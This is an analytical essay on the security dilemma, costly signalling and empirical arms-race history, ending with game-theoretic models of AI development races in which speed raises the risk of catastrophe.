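When states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones but attack has the advantage, a state needn't respond to a rival that buys only defences, and it will get some warning if the rival switches to offensive weapons. But a peaceful state may still want offensive weapons, for example because defences cost too much or because it has promised to help an ally. If defence has the advantage instead, other states can recognise an aggressor by the weapons it buys, and the aggressor gains little from them.

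*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which a larger offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. This challenges the assumption, held by most scholars in this tradition, that an offensive advantage makes the world more dangerous. The top left of the table may therefore not always be the worst position.

### Answering with something else

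A state that is unsure of its rival's motives can build defences instead of matching the rival's weapons or doing nothing. In the example above, matching saved 60 against a greedy rival and lost 20 against a peaceful one. Suppose defences would save 50 against the greedy rival and, because they are less alarming, lose only 5 against the peaceful one. Defences are then the best choice if the chance that the rival is greedy is between 9 and 60 per cent. Matching is better only above 60 per cent, when the state is fairly confident that it faces an aggressor.

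If attack had a large advantage, defences might save only 20. They would then be the best choice only between 20 and 27 per cent, and above that the state should match its rival. Defences therefore help an uncertain state most when they work well and look different from preparations for an attack.

Jervis's main example of answering with a different capability is the missile submarine. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each use land-based missiles to destroy the other's land-based missiles, so neither could ignore an increase in the other's arsenal. Submarine-launched missiles were much less suited to destroying other submarines, which were hard to find. If both sides had relied on submarines, each could have built as many as it wanted without giving the other a military reason to respond. Each needed enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate, and that number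 didn't depend on how many the rival had.

Critics replied that the number of missiles still mattered. They argued that allies might think a country with fewer missiles had given up the competition, and that a rival with more might use a few at a time to wear the other side down. Jervis answers that these dangers depend on beliefs, which governments can influence. If the country with fewer missiles convinces everyone that the difference is meaningless, its rival gains nothing by standing firm in a crisis.

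Research is a harder case because the same work can protect a country's own weapons and threaten its rival's. A country that doesn't want to threaten its rival's submarines could stop studying how to hunt them, but then it wouldn't know whether its own were safe. If it continues, the rival can't easily tell which purpose the researchers have in mind.

### What makes restraint believable

A state might also hold back, hoping to convince its rival that it is peaceful. Claiming to be peaceful is not enough, because an aggressor would say the same. Before the First World War, the Kaiser told a British newspaper that Germany was building its navy for use against Japan, and relations with Britain only got worse.

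A rival learns something from a state's restraint only if a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate it. Game theorists call such restraint a **costly signal**. Suppose that a security-seeking state and a greedy state both value the rival's trust at 6. If it gave up all its offensive weapons, the security-seeking state would lose 12 in protection, while the greedy state would lose 24 because it would also give up its chance of conquest. A smaller cut would reduce both losses proportionately.

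The greedy state would give up anything less than a quarter of its weapons to win that trust, so a cut of that size doesn't show which type of state is making it. The security seeker would give up as much as half, so a cut between a quarter and a half is convincing because only the security seeker would make it. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* likewise argues that concessions need to carry a moderate risk, because an aggressor will imitate a harmless concession and even a peaceful state will refuse a very dangerous one.

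The calculation fails if the greedy state values trust more, perhaps because it plans to exploit that trust later. If it valued trust at 15, it would accept a cut of up to 62.5 per cent, and no cut that the security seeker was willing to make would distinguish the two. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) states the general condition that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. His earlier model also predicts that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are expensive, are especially likely to hold back as a signal.

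Yoder and Haynes (2020) had people play Kydd's game in a laboratory for *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, and found strong evidence that signals shift behaviour in the directions he predicted. Laboratory players risk far less than governments do, so the result supports the logic of reassurance more than it supports any forecast about an arms race.

### If the signaller may soon be unstoppable

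AI could make reassurance much harder if it gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in any dispute indefinitely. A rival that saw this coming might attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

In the model, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and first chooses how large a sacrifice to make as a signal. The rival sees the signal but not the motive, and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

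In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 30 in a war, and the rival loses 200 if the United States exploits its advantage. An aggressive United States would gain 100 from doing so, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Without war or exploitation, both sides get zero. The rival therefore prefers war whenever it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 15 per cent.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill:

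| Signal | When the sender pays | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least 100 |

A public promise **ties hands** if breaking it would damage a government's reputation. An aggressive government would still gain 60 by breaking the promise if the penalty were 40, but would gain nothing if the penalty were 100 or more. The rival never learns whether the government is aggressive, but it can stay at peace when the penalty is that high because either kind of government would keep the promise.

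A **sunk cost** doesn't change what the United States will want to do once it has the advantage, and it doesn't reveal motives either. An aggressive government would accept a sunk cost of up to 130 to be left alone, because it would then gain 100 and avoid losing 30 in a war. A restrained government would accept only up to 30, the loss it would avoid. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. An **instalment cost**, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fails for the same reason.

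A **reducible cost** works like a deposit. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The penalty doesn't depend on American voters, who might not punish a president for mistreating a foreign adversary.

In practice, it would be hard to make either a penalty or a deposit large enough. A country with overwhelming power might care little about its reputation, and might even take the deposit back by force. If AI made the country vastly richer, a deposit that is enormous today might seem trivial.

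Leaders can change too. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival should attack despite a signal if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive exceeds the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation. That ratio is 15 per cent here. They apply this to tying hands, but a penalty of 100 would also restrain a newly aggressive government unless it valued exploitation at more than 100. The problem is most serious when the rival relies on the government's character instead of its incentives.

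These results apply to a rival that is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that real governments would be much less certain. If a rival saw a 30 per cent chance of a decisive advantage and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would exploit it, the combined risk would be 12 per cent, and the rival would stay at peace without any signal. Weak measures such as regular diplomacy, or a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force, might then be enough to keep a nervous rival below its threshold.

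### Is AI a weapon of attack?

How far these ideas apply to AI depends partly on whether a rival can tell what capability research is for. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms a country's neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because that leaves only a military explanation. By that test, a foreign government can infer very little from a data centre, because it has an obvious commercial use but the same chips could also help to plan a cyberattack.

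Patell and Guest give further reasons to think that the two can't be separated. Making a system better in general may also give it dangerous capabilities, which its developer would then have to remove deliberately. Even a system without them might help scientists invent something with military uses. Training a system to refuse to help with an attack offers limited protection, since anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can undo that training with few resources. Foreign governments may also not distinguish between companies and states. When the company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

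One exception is that a government can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own computer networks, which protects it without obviously threatening anyone. But the search may also reveal how to attack others who run the same software, as research on hunting submarines can. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons with built-in limits. A weapon that switches itself off over a rival's territory only has to detect its location, whereas one that can fire only in retaliation has to determine who attacked first, and either side might try to fool it. But these are all uses of finished systems. Spending on general capability gives a rival much less evidence of whether it is meant for attack or defense, so it belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike.

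It is less clear whether AI belongs on the left or the right of that row. Those who expect AI to favour attack think it could produce new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective foreign propaganda. A small lead might also grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, leaving the follower little time to respond.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. Jervis argues that when two countries can each survive an attack and retaliate, the effect is much like that of a strong defensive advantage. A country with far better AI would still have to reduce that retaliation to a level it could bear, which Patell and Guest consider technically very demanding. As long as that remains true, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind on AI can protect its survival by keeping its missiles safe, though it might still lose wealth, influence or a smaller conflict. A state without nuclear weapons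 or a nuclear-armed ally lacks that protection, so it has more reason to worry about a rival's lead.

For companies, attack and defence are even harder to separate, because keeping a customer also denies that customer to a rival. The idea of costly signals applies to companies more directly. Patell and Guest note that developers already have an interest in making their systems follow instructions reliably, so spending on research on this may reveal little about their intentions. To prove its restraint, a company would have to give up something that a company determined to win would keep, such as an early release or part of its training budget.

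## Have states matched their rivals' spending, and what followed?

A state with a dangerous neighbour can respond to the danger, to the size of the neighbour's military budget, or to both. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, tried to separate these influences using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's risk of a deadly military dispute with another state from factors such as distance, relative power, trade and whether both sides were democracies, then compared that risk with the country's military spending. After allowing for other influences such as rivals' budgets, they found that each extra percentage point of risk was associated with about 3 per cent more military spending. On average, a country spending $10 billion would add roughly $1.5 billion if its risk rose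 from 2 to 7 per cent.

However, *Forecasting military expenditure* tests this model's forecasts and finds that a country's past spending, institutions and economy improve predictions of next year's budget more than its security environment does. Both findings can be true, since a government may raise its budget in response to a threat and then keep it near the new level for decades.

### Do budgets respond to budgets?

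Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, measured how countries responded to their neighbours' military spending, using five-year averages for 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. A country spent about 0.6 percentage points more of its national income on arms where its neighbours spent one point more of theirs. In Richardson's equations, if two neighbours both responded this strongly, their spending would eventually level off, because the product of their responses, 0.6 × 0.6, is less than 1.

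The race can still be expensive. Collier and Hoeffler imagine that Chile and Argentina respond only to each other's military spending, and that Chile buys $100 million of aircraft it hadn't budgeted for. Argentina responds, Chile responds in turn, and by the time both settle, Chile has spent an extra $157 million and Argentina an extra $95 million, which gives Chile an advantage of $62 million. If something had pushed both countries to add $100 million at once, each would have ended up adding $252 million, and neither would have gained on the other.

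A war between neighbours pushes up both their military budgets at once, and can affect the two sides very unequally. After Ethiopia and Eritrea fought over their border, military spending was 7 per cent of national income in Ethiopia and 24 per cent in Eritrea, which has far fewer people.

Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that their 0.6 may reflect imitation rather than fear, since a government unsure how much defence it needs may copy its neighbours. Some of their other results are also fragile. In 2002 they found no sign that development aid ended up in military budgets, but in *Unintended Consequences* (2007) they concluded from data for the same four decades that aid fuels regional arms races.

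*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) found little sign that hostility drives the pattern. In data for 1988 to 2003 on 103 countries, most of them outside the Cold War alliances, a 10 per cent rise in spending by all the states that affected a country's security went with a rise of about 1.2 per cent in the share of income it spent on arms. Whether those states were rivals made almost no difference, although a rival's budget should matter more than a friendly neighbour's if hostility is the cause.

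A further analysis estimated separately how each of 35 countries responded to its rivals' spending. In eight, including Turkey, Ethiopia and Sudan, spending clearly moved in the same direction as their rivals'. In five it clearly moved in the opposite direction, and the other 22 showed no reliable response. The individual results are shaky because there are at most 16 years of data per country, but if states generally matched their rivals, more than eight should have shown a clear positive response.

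One of the five was Pakistan, even though India and Pakistan had long been the best statistical example of an arms race. The measure may explain some of this, because Pakistan's military budget could grow in rupees while falling as a share of its income. The older evidence also depends on the method. Dunne and colleagues note an analysis by Ido Oren in which the apparent race disappears once the model includes hostility between the two countries. India also has to consider China, so Pakistan probably has more reason to watch India's budget than India has to watch Pakistan's.

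Greece and Turkey look like a case of matching, since they are old antagonists and both spend heavily on arms. In *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000) treated each country's military spending in each year from 1958 to 1997 as a choice between a high and a low share of national income. Greece's low share averaged about 4.4 per cent and its high share about 6.5 per cent. For Turkey, the figures were 3.9 and 5.3 per cent.

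| Years | Greece | Turkey | Events around the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–60 | Low | Low | |
| 1961–67 | Low | High | Military coup in Turkey |
| 1968–73 | Low | Low | Military coup in Greece |
| 1974–83 | High | High | Turkey invades Cyprus |
| 1984–88 | High | Low | Military rule ends in Turkey |
| 1989–97 | Low | Low | The Cold War ends |

A country playing tit-for-tat would have copied the other's spending level a year later. The data are inconsistent with this for both countries, and fit with each deciding independently. Spending levels tended strongly to persist. Once Greece was spending heavily, it had a 96 per cent chance of doing so again the next year. However, the evidence for independence is weak because the two countries changed levels only a handful of times in 40 years.

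The Greek and Turkish military budgets did jump together in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus, but Greece would have been reacting to the invasion rather than to Turkey's spending. A shared shock, an arms lobby or a common enemy can each make two budgets rise together without either state matching the other. States can also react to each other without their budgets moving together. A government that foresees its rival's build-up may spend first, and one that answers expensive bombers with cheap air defences is reacting even though its budget barely moves.

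Dunne and Smith (2007) review such tests in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and conclude that how strongly a country reacts to a rival probably changes over time, and that no pair of countries can be understood apart from the wider strategic setting. They also suspect that researchers concentrate on similar rivals buying similar weapons because these races are the easiest to estimate. Working out what a government was responding to usually requires looking at what its leaders said and what they built.

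### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain adopted its rule of equalling the next two navies combined in 1889, when Germany did not yet have a large fleet. The rule was aimed at France and Russia. Under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a fleet of 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to be safe from France and Russia. He didn't expect to equal the Royal Navy.

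In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them nearly obsolete. Britain's large stock of older ships lost much of its value, and German yards could now compete on nearly equal terms. Three years later, British ministers heard that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. Parliament paid for eight for Britain in a single year, but Germany turned out to have nine by that spring.

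That March Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would now keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany's existing programme provided for, and would build two for every ship Germany added to it. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany 17, a margin of about 70 per cent.

Britain could keep this up partly because it had more to lose at sea. It imported about four-fifths of its wheat, and it had only a small army to pay for. Germany had to worry about the French and Russian armies, and it shifted money back to its own army as Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Germany's naval budget was more than half the size of its army budget in 1911 and about a third in 1913.

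Unequal exposure also made a bargain difficult. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. For Britain, that promise might have meant standing aside while Germany defeated France, then facing a much stronger Germany alone.

Matching did keep Britain in control of the sea. It blockaded Germany throughout the war, and the German battle fleet seldom left port after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Tirpitz's fleet had almost the opposite effect from the one he intended, because Britain settled its quarrels with France and Russia and brought ships home to face Germany.

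Historians disagree about whether the naval race helped to cause the war. Those who think it did stress that it turned British opinion against Germany and pushed Britain towards France. Others point out that Britain had effectively won the race by 1912, and that the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans and centred on armies. Nobody can know whether Germany would have stopped at 17 ships or caught up if Britain had built fewer.

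### Unequal ratios in the Washington treaty

After the war the United States, Britain and Japan began a new round of battleship building. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction. The treaty that followed in February 1922 set these limits on total tonnage:

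| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The signatories also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new ships of this kind for ten years.

The argument for allowing Japan a smaller fleet was that it had only one ocean to defend. If the United States had kept half its permitted fleet in the Atlantic, it would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific, less than Japan's 315,000. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made Japan harder to attack without enlarging its fleet.

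Many Japanese officers still thought 60 per cent was too low and wanted 70. They assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 50 per cent larger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than Japan's if Japan got 70 per cent, and 67 per cent larger if it got 60, so they expected to survive a war at 70 but lose one at 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese government's telegrams and knew that it would accept 60 if pressed.

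Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan couldn't win a building race against a much richer country. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the government's budget. The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but the signatories competed in cruisers instead until a treaty in 1930 limited those too.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed. The United States responded slowly at first, but in July 1940 Congress approved enough new ships to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. Japan's navy had about 70 per cent of American naval strength in 1941, and its planners expected that share to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Some of them took this as a reason to fight soon.

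Japan's navy had resented the ratio for limiting Japan, but it limited the United States more, since the United States could have afforded a far larger fleet. A poorer state can gain from a limit that allows its rival more. It is less clear whether the treaty made the Pacific safer. Critics say it left the United States and Britain too weak to deter Japan in the 1930s, while defenders reply that Congress didn't fund even the ships the treaty allowed. The ratio had only a small part in what came later, since the Depression and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also changed Japanese politics.

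### China's arsenal and the problem of two rivals

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but chose not to match the American and Soviet arsenals. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at roughly 40,000 in the 1980s, while China kept a few hundred at most. Its leaders reasoned that an enemy would be deterred from attacking if even a few Chinese missiles might survive and destroy some of the enemy's cities.

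China saved a great deal of money by not matching its rivals' nuclear spending, and no nuclear power attacked it. That doesn't prove its small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. Soviet officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites during the 1969 border clashes, and why they held back remains uncertain. In other years, perhaps no nuclear power intended to attack.

The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile at in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in the desert. China hasn't fully explained the buildup. It may be protecting its ability to retaliate, fearing that better American missile defences and more accurate weapons have made a small force vulnerable. It may also want to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The silos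 fit both explanations, just as an arms buildup can fit both the spiral and deterrence models.

The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, which puts it far ahead of China, with 600, but roughly level with Russia, with about 4,300. Some Americans conclude that the United States should be able to match the two combined. But if Russia also insists on equality with the United States, both countries can meet their goals only if China has no weapons. With China at 600, the United States would keep trying to move 600 ahead of Russia, and Russia would keep trying to close the gap.

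U.S. officials have stopped short of endorsing that rule. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States didn't need more nuclear weapons than its competitors combined to deter them. A few months later, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress reported that the country must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that it would need a larger force, a different mix of weapons, or both. By 2024 Biden's officials were also saying that the country might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years.

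The disagreement is largely about targets. American plans have long included destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Aiming two warheads at each of 300 new Chinese silos takes 600 warheads, more than a third of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under New START, its last arms treaty with Russia. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in 2023 that the United States should give up this aim because it can't hope to destroy enough of either Russia's or China's weapons to escape terrible retaliation. It would then have no reason to add warheads in response to new Chinese silos, much as in Jervis's example of the missile submarines. Supporters of targeting reply that destroying even some of an enemy's weapons could save many American lives. They also share the older worry about losing the confidence of allies.

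New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new treaty, which his administration wants China to join. China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads without building more missiles, because many of their existing missiles carry fewer than they were designed to hold.

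### NATO's uniform target

Allies have to decide how much each should contribute against a threat that endangers some more than others. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on security by 2035. This includes 3.5 per cent for armed forces and other core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent for related things such as roads, ports and protecting computer networks. The previous guideline was 2 per cent.

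Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, objected that Spain could provide the forces NATO had asked of it for 2.1 per cent of GDP. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that Spain was free to choose its own path but would find that it needed 3.5 per cent. For Spain, the difference of 1.4 percentage points is more than €20 billion a year.

Poland, which borders both Russian territory and Belarus, was already spending about 4.5 per cent of GDP on defence in 2025. Spain, at the other end of Europe, is clearly less exposed to Russia, and many of its security worries lie in North Africa and the Sahel. But the same alliance protects both countries, and if each member paid only for its own exposure, the safest would leave most of the bill to those nearest the danger.

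We also learn little from a percentage of national income about what the money buys or which rival it is meant to counter. Greece met the old 2 per cent guideline for years, largely because of Turkey, a fellow NATO member. In 2024 the alliance spent about ten times as much as Russia at market exchange rates. That comparison overstates NATO's advantage, because soldiers and shells cost less in Russia and the United States has commitments all over the world, but it shows that the 3.5 per cent target isn't an attempt to match Russia's budget.

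Only three NATO members met the guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2014, when the alliance set a ten-year deadline for it. NATO later estimated that all of them would meet it in 2025. The guideline made low spending embarrassing for governments. But Russia also seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and American presidents complained throughout about their allies' spending, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase the guideline caused.

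### From battleships to AI

A battleship took two or three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. Britain still badly overestimated the German fleet in 1909, but it had years to discover the mistake, and Germany had years to respond to the eight battleships Britain ordered. An AI developer can train a new system in months and keep it secret, so a rival that waits for proof may already be behind, while acting sooner risks responding to a false rumour.

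The Washington negotiators could also list existing ships by name for disposal, and crews sank them or broke them up. A government could shut a data centre in much the same way, but it couldn't scrap a training method that hundreds of engineers already know. A better method could also make an AI developer's older systems obsolete, as happened to Britain's older battleships when the *Dreadnought* appeared. Years of higher spending would then have bought a smaller lead than the totals suggest.

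Finally, taxes fund navies and nuclear forces, whereas an AI company can sell the use of its chips. Its spending may rise because customers want more, even if its rivals' spending stays the same. Competing companies also share customers, investors and chip suppliers, so a surge in demand or a better chip could raise all their budgets in the same year, much as the conflict over Cyprus raised military spending in both Greece and Turkey.

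## What changes when the race itself can cause a catastrophe?

The contest models described so far left out each side's exposure to a catastrophe caused by the race. Adding it gives each side a reason to spend less, but how much less depends on whether cutting its own spending would make it safer.

### Adding danger to the contest

Suppose companies A and B compete again in the raffle-like contest, where each one's chance of winning is its share of total spending. The prize is worth 100 to each, and without any risk of catastrophe, each spends 25. Now suppose that spending speeds up development and makes a catastrophe more likely. B has other businesses to lose, so it expects to lose one unit for every unit that either company spends. A expects to lose nothing from a catastrophe.

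A dollar of spending now costs B two dollars, one in cash and one in added danger, so B stops when the next dollar would bring back less than two. A still stops when the next dollar would bring back less than one. If A spends x1 and B spends x2, the two conditions are:

100·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1

100·x1/(x1 + x2)² = 2

Dividing the second condition by the first gives x1 = 2·x2, so A spends twice as much as B. Substituting this into the first condition gives 22.2 for A and 11.1 for B.

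| Who is exposed to the hazard | A spends | B spends | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only B | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | −11.1 |
| Both | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When B cuts its spending, A also spends a little less, because a weaker rival is cheaper to beat. A already has a two-in-three chance of winning against B's spending of 11.1. If it spent another dollar, the improvement in its chances would be worth less than that dollar.

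This result depends on the prize being worth the same to both. If it were worth only 25 to A, without the hazard A would spend 4 against B's 16. Exposing B to the hazard would cut B's budget to 11.1 and raise A's to 5.6, because A would have a better chance of winning. Total spending would still fall, from 20 to 16.7. The example also assumes that each company knows the other's exposure and that A spends only to win. A company that would spend 25 regardless, because its customers want better products, wouldn't respond to B.

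When only B is exposed, it expects to lose 11.1 by competing. Quitting would still be wrong, because B would lose 22.2 if A went on spending 22.2. B faces the danger from A's spending whether or not B competes, so the only danger that can affect B's decision is the danger its own spending adds.

When both companies are exposed to the risk, each still ignores the harm it does to the other. If each counted that harm as its own, each dollar of spending would cost it three dollars, and it would spend 8.3 instead of 12.5. They would still spend that much because they are competing for the prize.

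*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure these two motives in a model of three AI companies. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research, chosen to serve the three companies best, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks. Removing it after each company has been made to count all the harm it causes closes less, and the average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the average is 44 per cent.

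These shares depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, then sets the link between speed and winning at whatever strength makes that choice rational. Gan therefore attributes to the contest all the speed that impatience and ignored harm can't explain. If Gan had assumed a slower race, there would be less speed to attribute to the contest.

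In some versions of the model, slowing down doesn't reduce risk. Gan separates the danger of training a more capable system from the danger of having one in use. Slower research gives safety work more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent at each level. If safety research achieved nothing, those extra months would only add danger.

### Speed against safety

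In the first well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams of differing skill each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest combined skill and speed wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. Each team can gain by cutting its own safety even though this makes a disaster more likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* takes this result as a starting point for policy. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see another win. It also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is only just behind can see exactly how much safety to give up.

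*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the system's arrival.

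If the same total resources are spread across more companies, each spends a larger share of its own on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of companies, it is so dangerous that even the company that wins the race should expect to be worse off for building it, yet they all keep racing.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI built at racing speed has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which a company would lose 200, and is otherwise worth 100 to the winner. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But if a rival builds the system first, the company gets no prize and its expected loss is 0.4 × 200, or 80. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda said a company can have reason to race at a loss because a catastrophe would hit it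 whether or not it had taken part.

The same cut-off determines whether giving companies more resources can make AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They make it more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because each company can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The model also suggests that executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on development may be sincere, since a rule that slows everyone could leave each company better off.

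Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In a model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All competitors in the model choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Polborn later co-wrote the 2026 paper with the opposite result, which is a good reason not to base merger policy on either model alone.

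### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In these models each company chooses once, so it can't slow down to see whether its rival will follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the companies do.

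No catastrophe can occur while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Once the more capable company passes the threshold, a catastrophe can occur at any moment, at a rate λ that may grow as the frontier moves further above it. Pausing doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it catches up.

In the model, development costs nothing, and a company's profit is exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Its own progress raises profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, profits grow when both companies advance equally. Companies discount future profits at rate r.

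Suppose that the companies are level, exactly on the threshold, and that λ is the same at any distance above it. If both **pace**, they advance at speed g and stay safe. Their profits grow at g(α − β), so the value of all future profits, per unit of today's, is:

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. That risk works like a higher discount rate, so racing is worth:

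1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than that of racing. The discount rate cancels, leaving:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth in profits that both companies give up by pacing. If α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and g is one half, that growth is 5 per cent a year. The companies are then jointly better off pacing if the annual risk of disaster from racing exceeds 5 per cent. If r is 0.15 and the risk is 10 per cent, pacing is worth 10 and racing about 6.7.

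This comparison tells us which of two joint outcomes the companies should prefer. Whether either outcome would last is a separate matter, because one company could change course alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each company's speed depends only on the current positions of both companies and the threshold. They find two cut-offs:

| Annual risk | In this example | What can be an equilibrium |
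|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

The lower cut-off has the same value as the condition above, but for a different reason. If the companies start level, one that races forever never falls behind. It therefore sets the frontier and does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. If joint racing is better for both companies than joint pacing, either can secure at least that better outcome by starting to race, so pacing collapses.

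The upper cut-off comes from the case of a company slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to speed g, the leader can keep the frontier on the threshold and stay safe for a while. But its rival doesn't slow, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α instead of the (1 − g)(α − β) it would give up if both slowed. In the example, the leader gives up 15 per cent a year by slowing alone, three times as much as when both slow.

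At a risk of 10 per cent, then, both companies would rather pace, but either can still be right to race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes this problem easier to solve, because a company that paces gives up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, and racing from every position would no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 10 per cent. However, if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

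Under the pacing strategy, when one company is ahead, the follower races until it draws level. Meanwhile, the leader slows down or pauses, provided that this leaves it better off than keeping its lead, though sometimes it does best to race a little further first. Once level, the companies wait for the threshold to reach them if they are above it, then advance with it. A follower that slowed down as a gesture of goodwill would do harm, because it would lengthen the leader's wait and make the leader less willing to wait at all.

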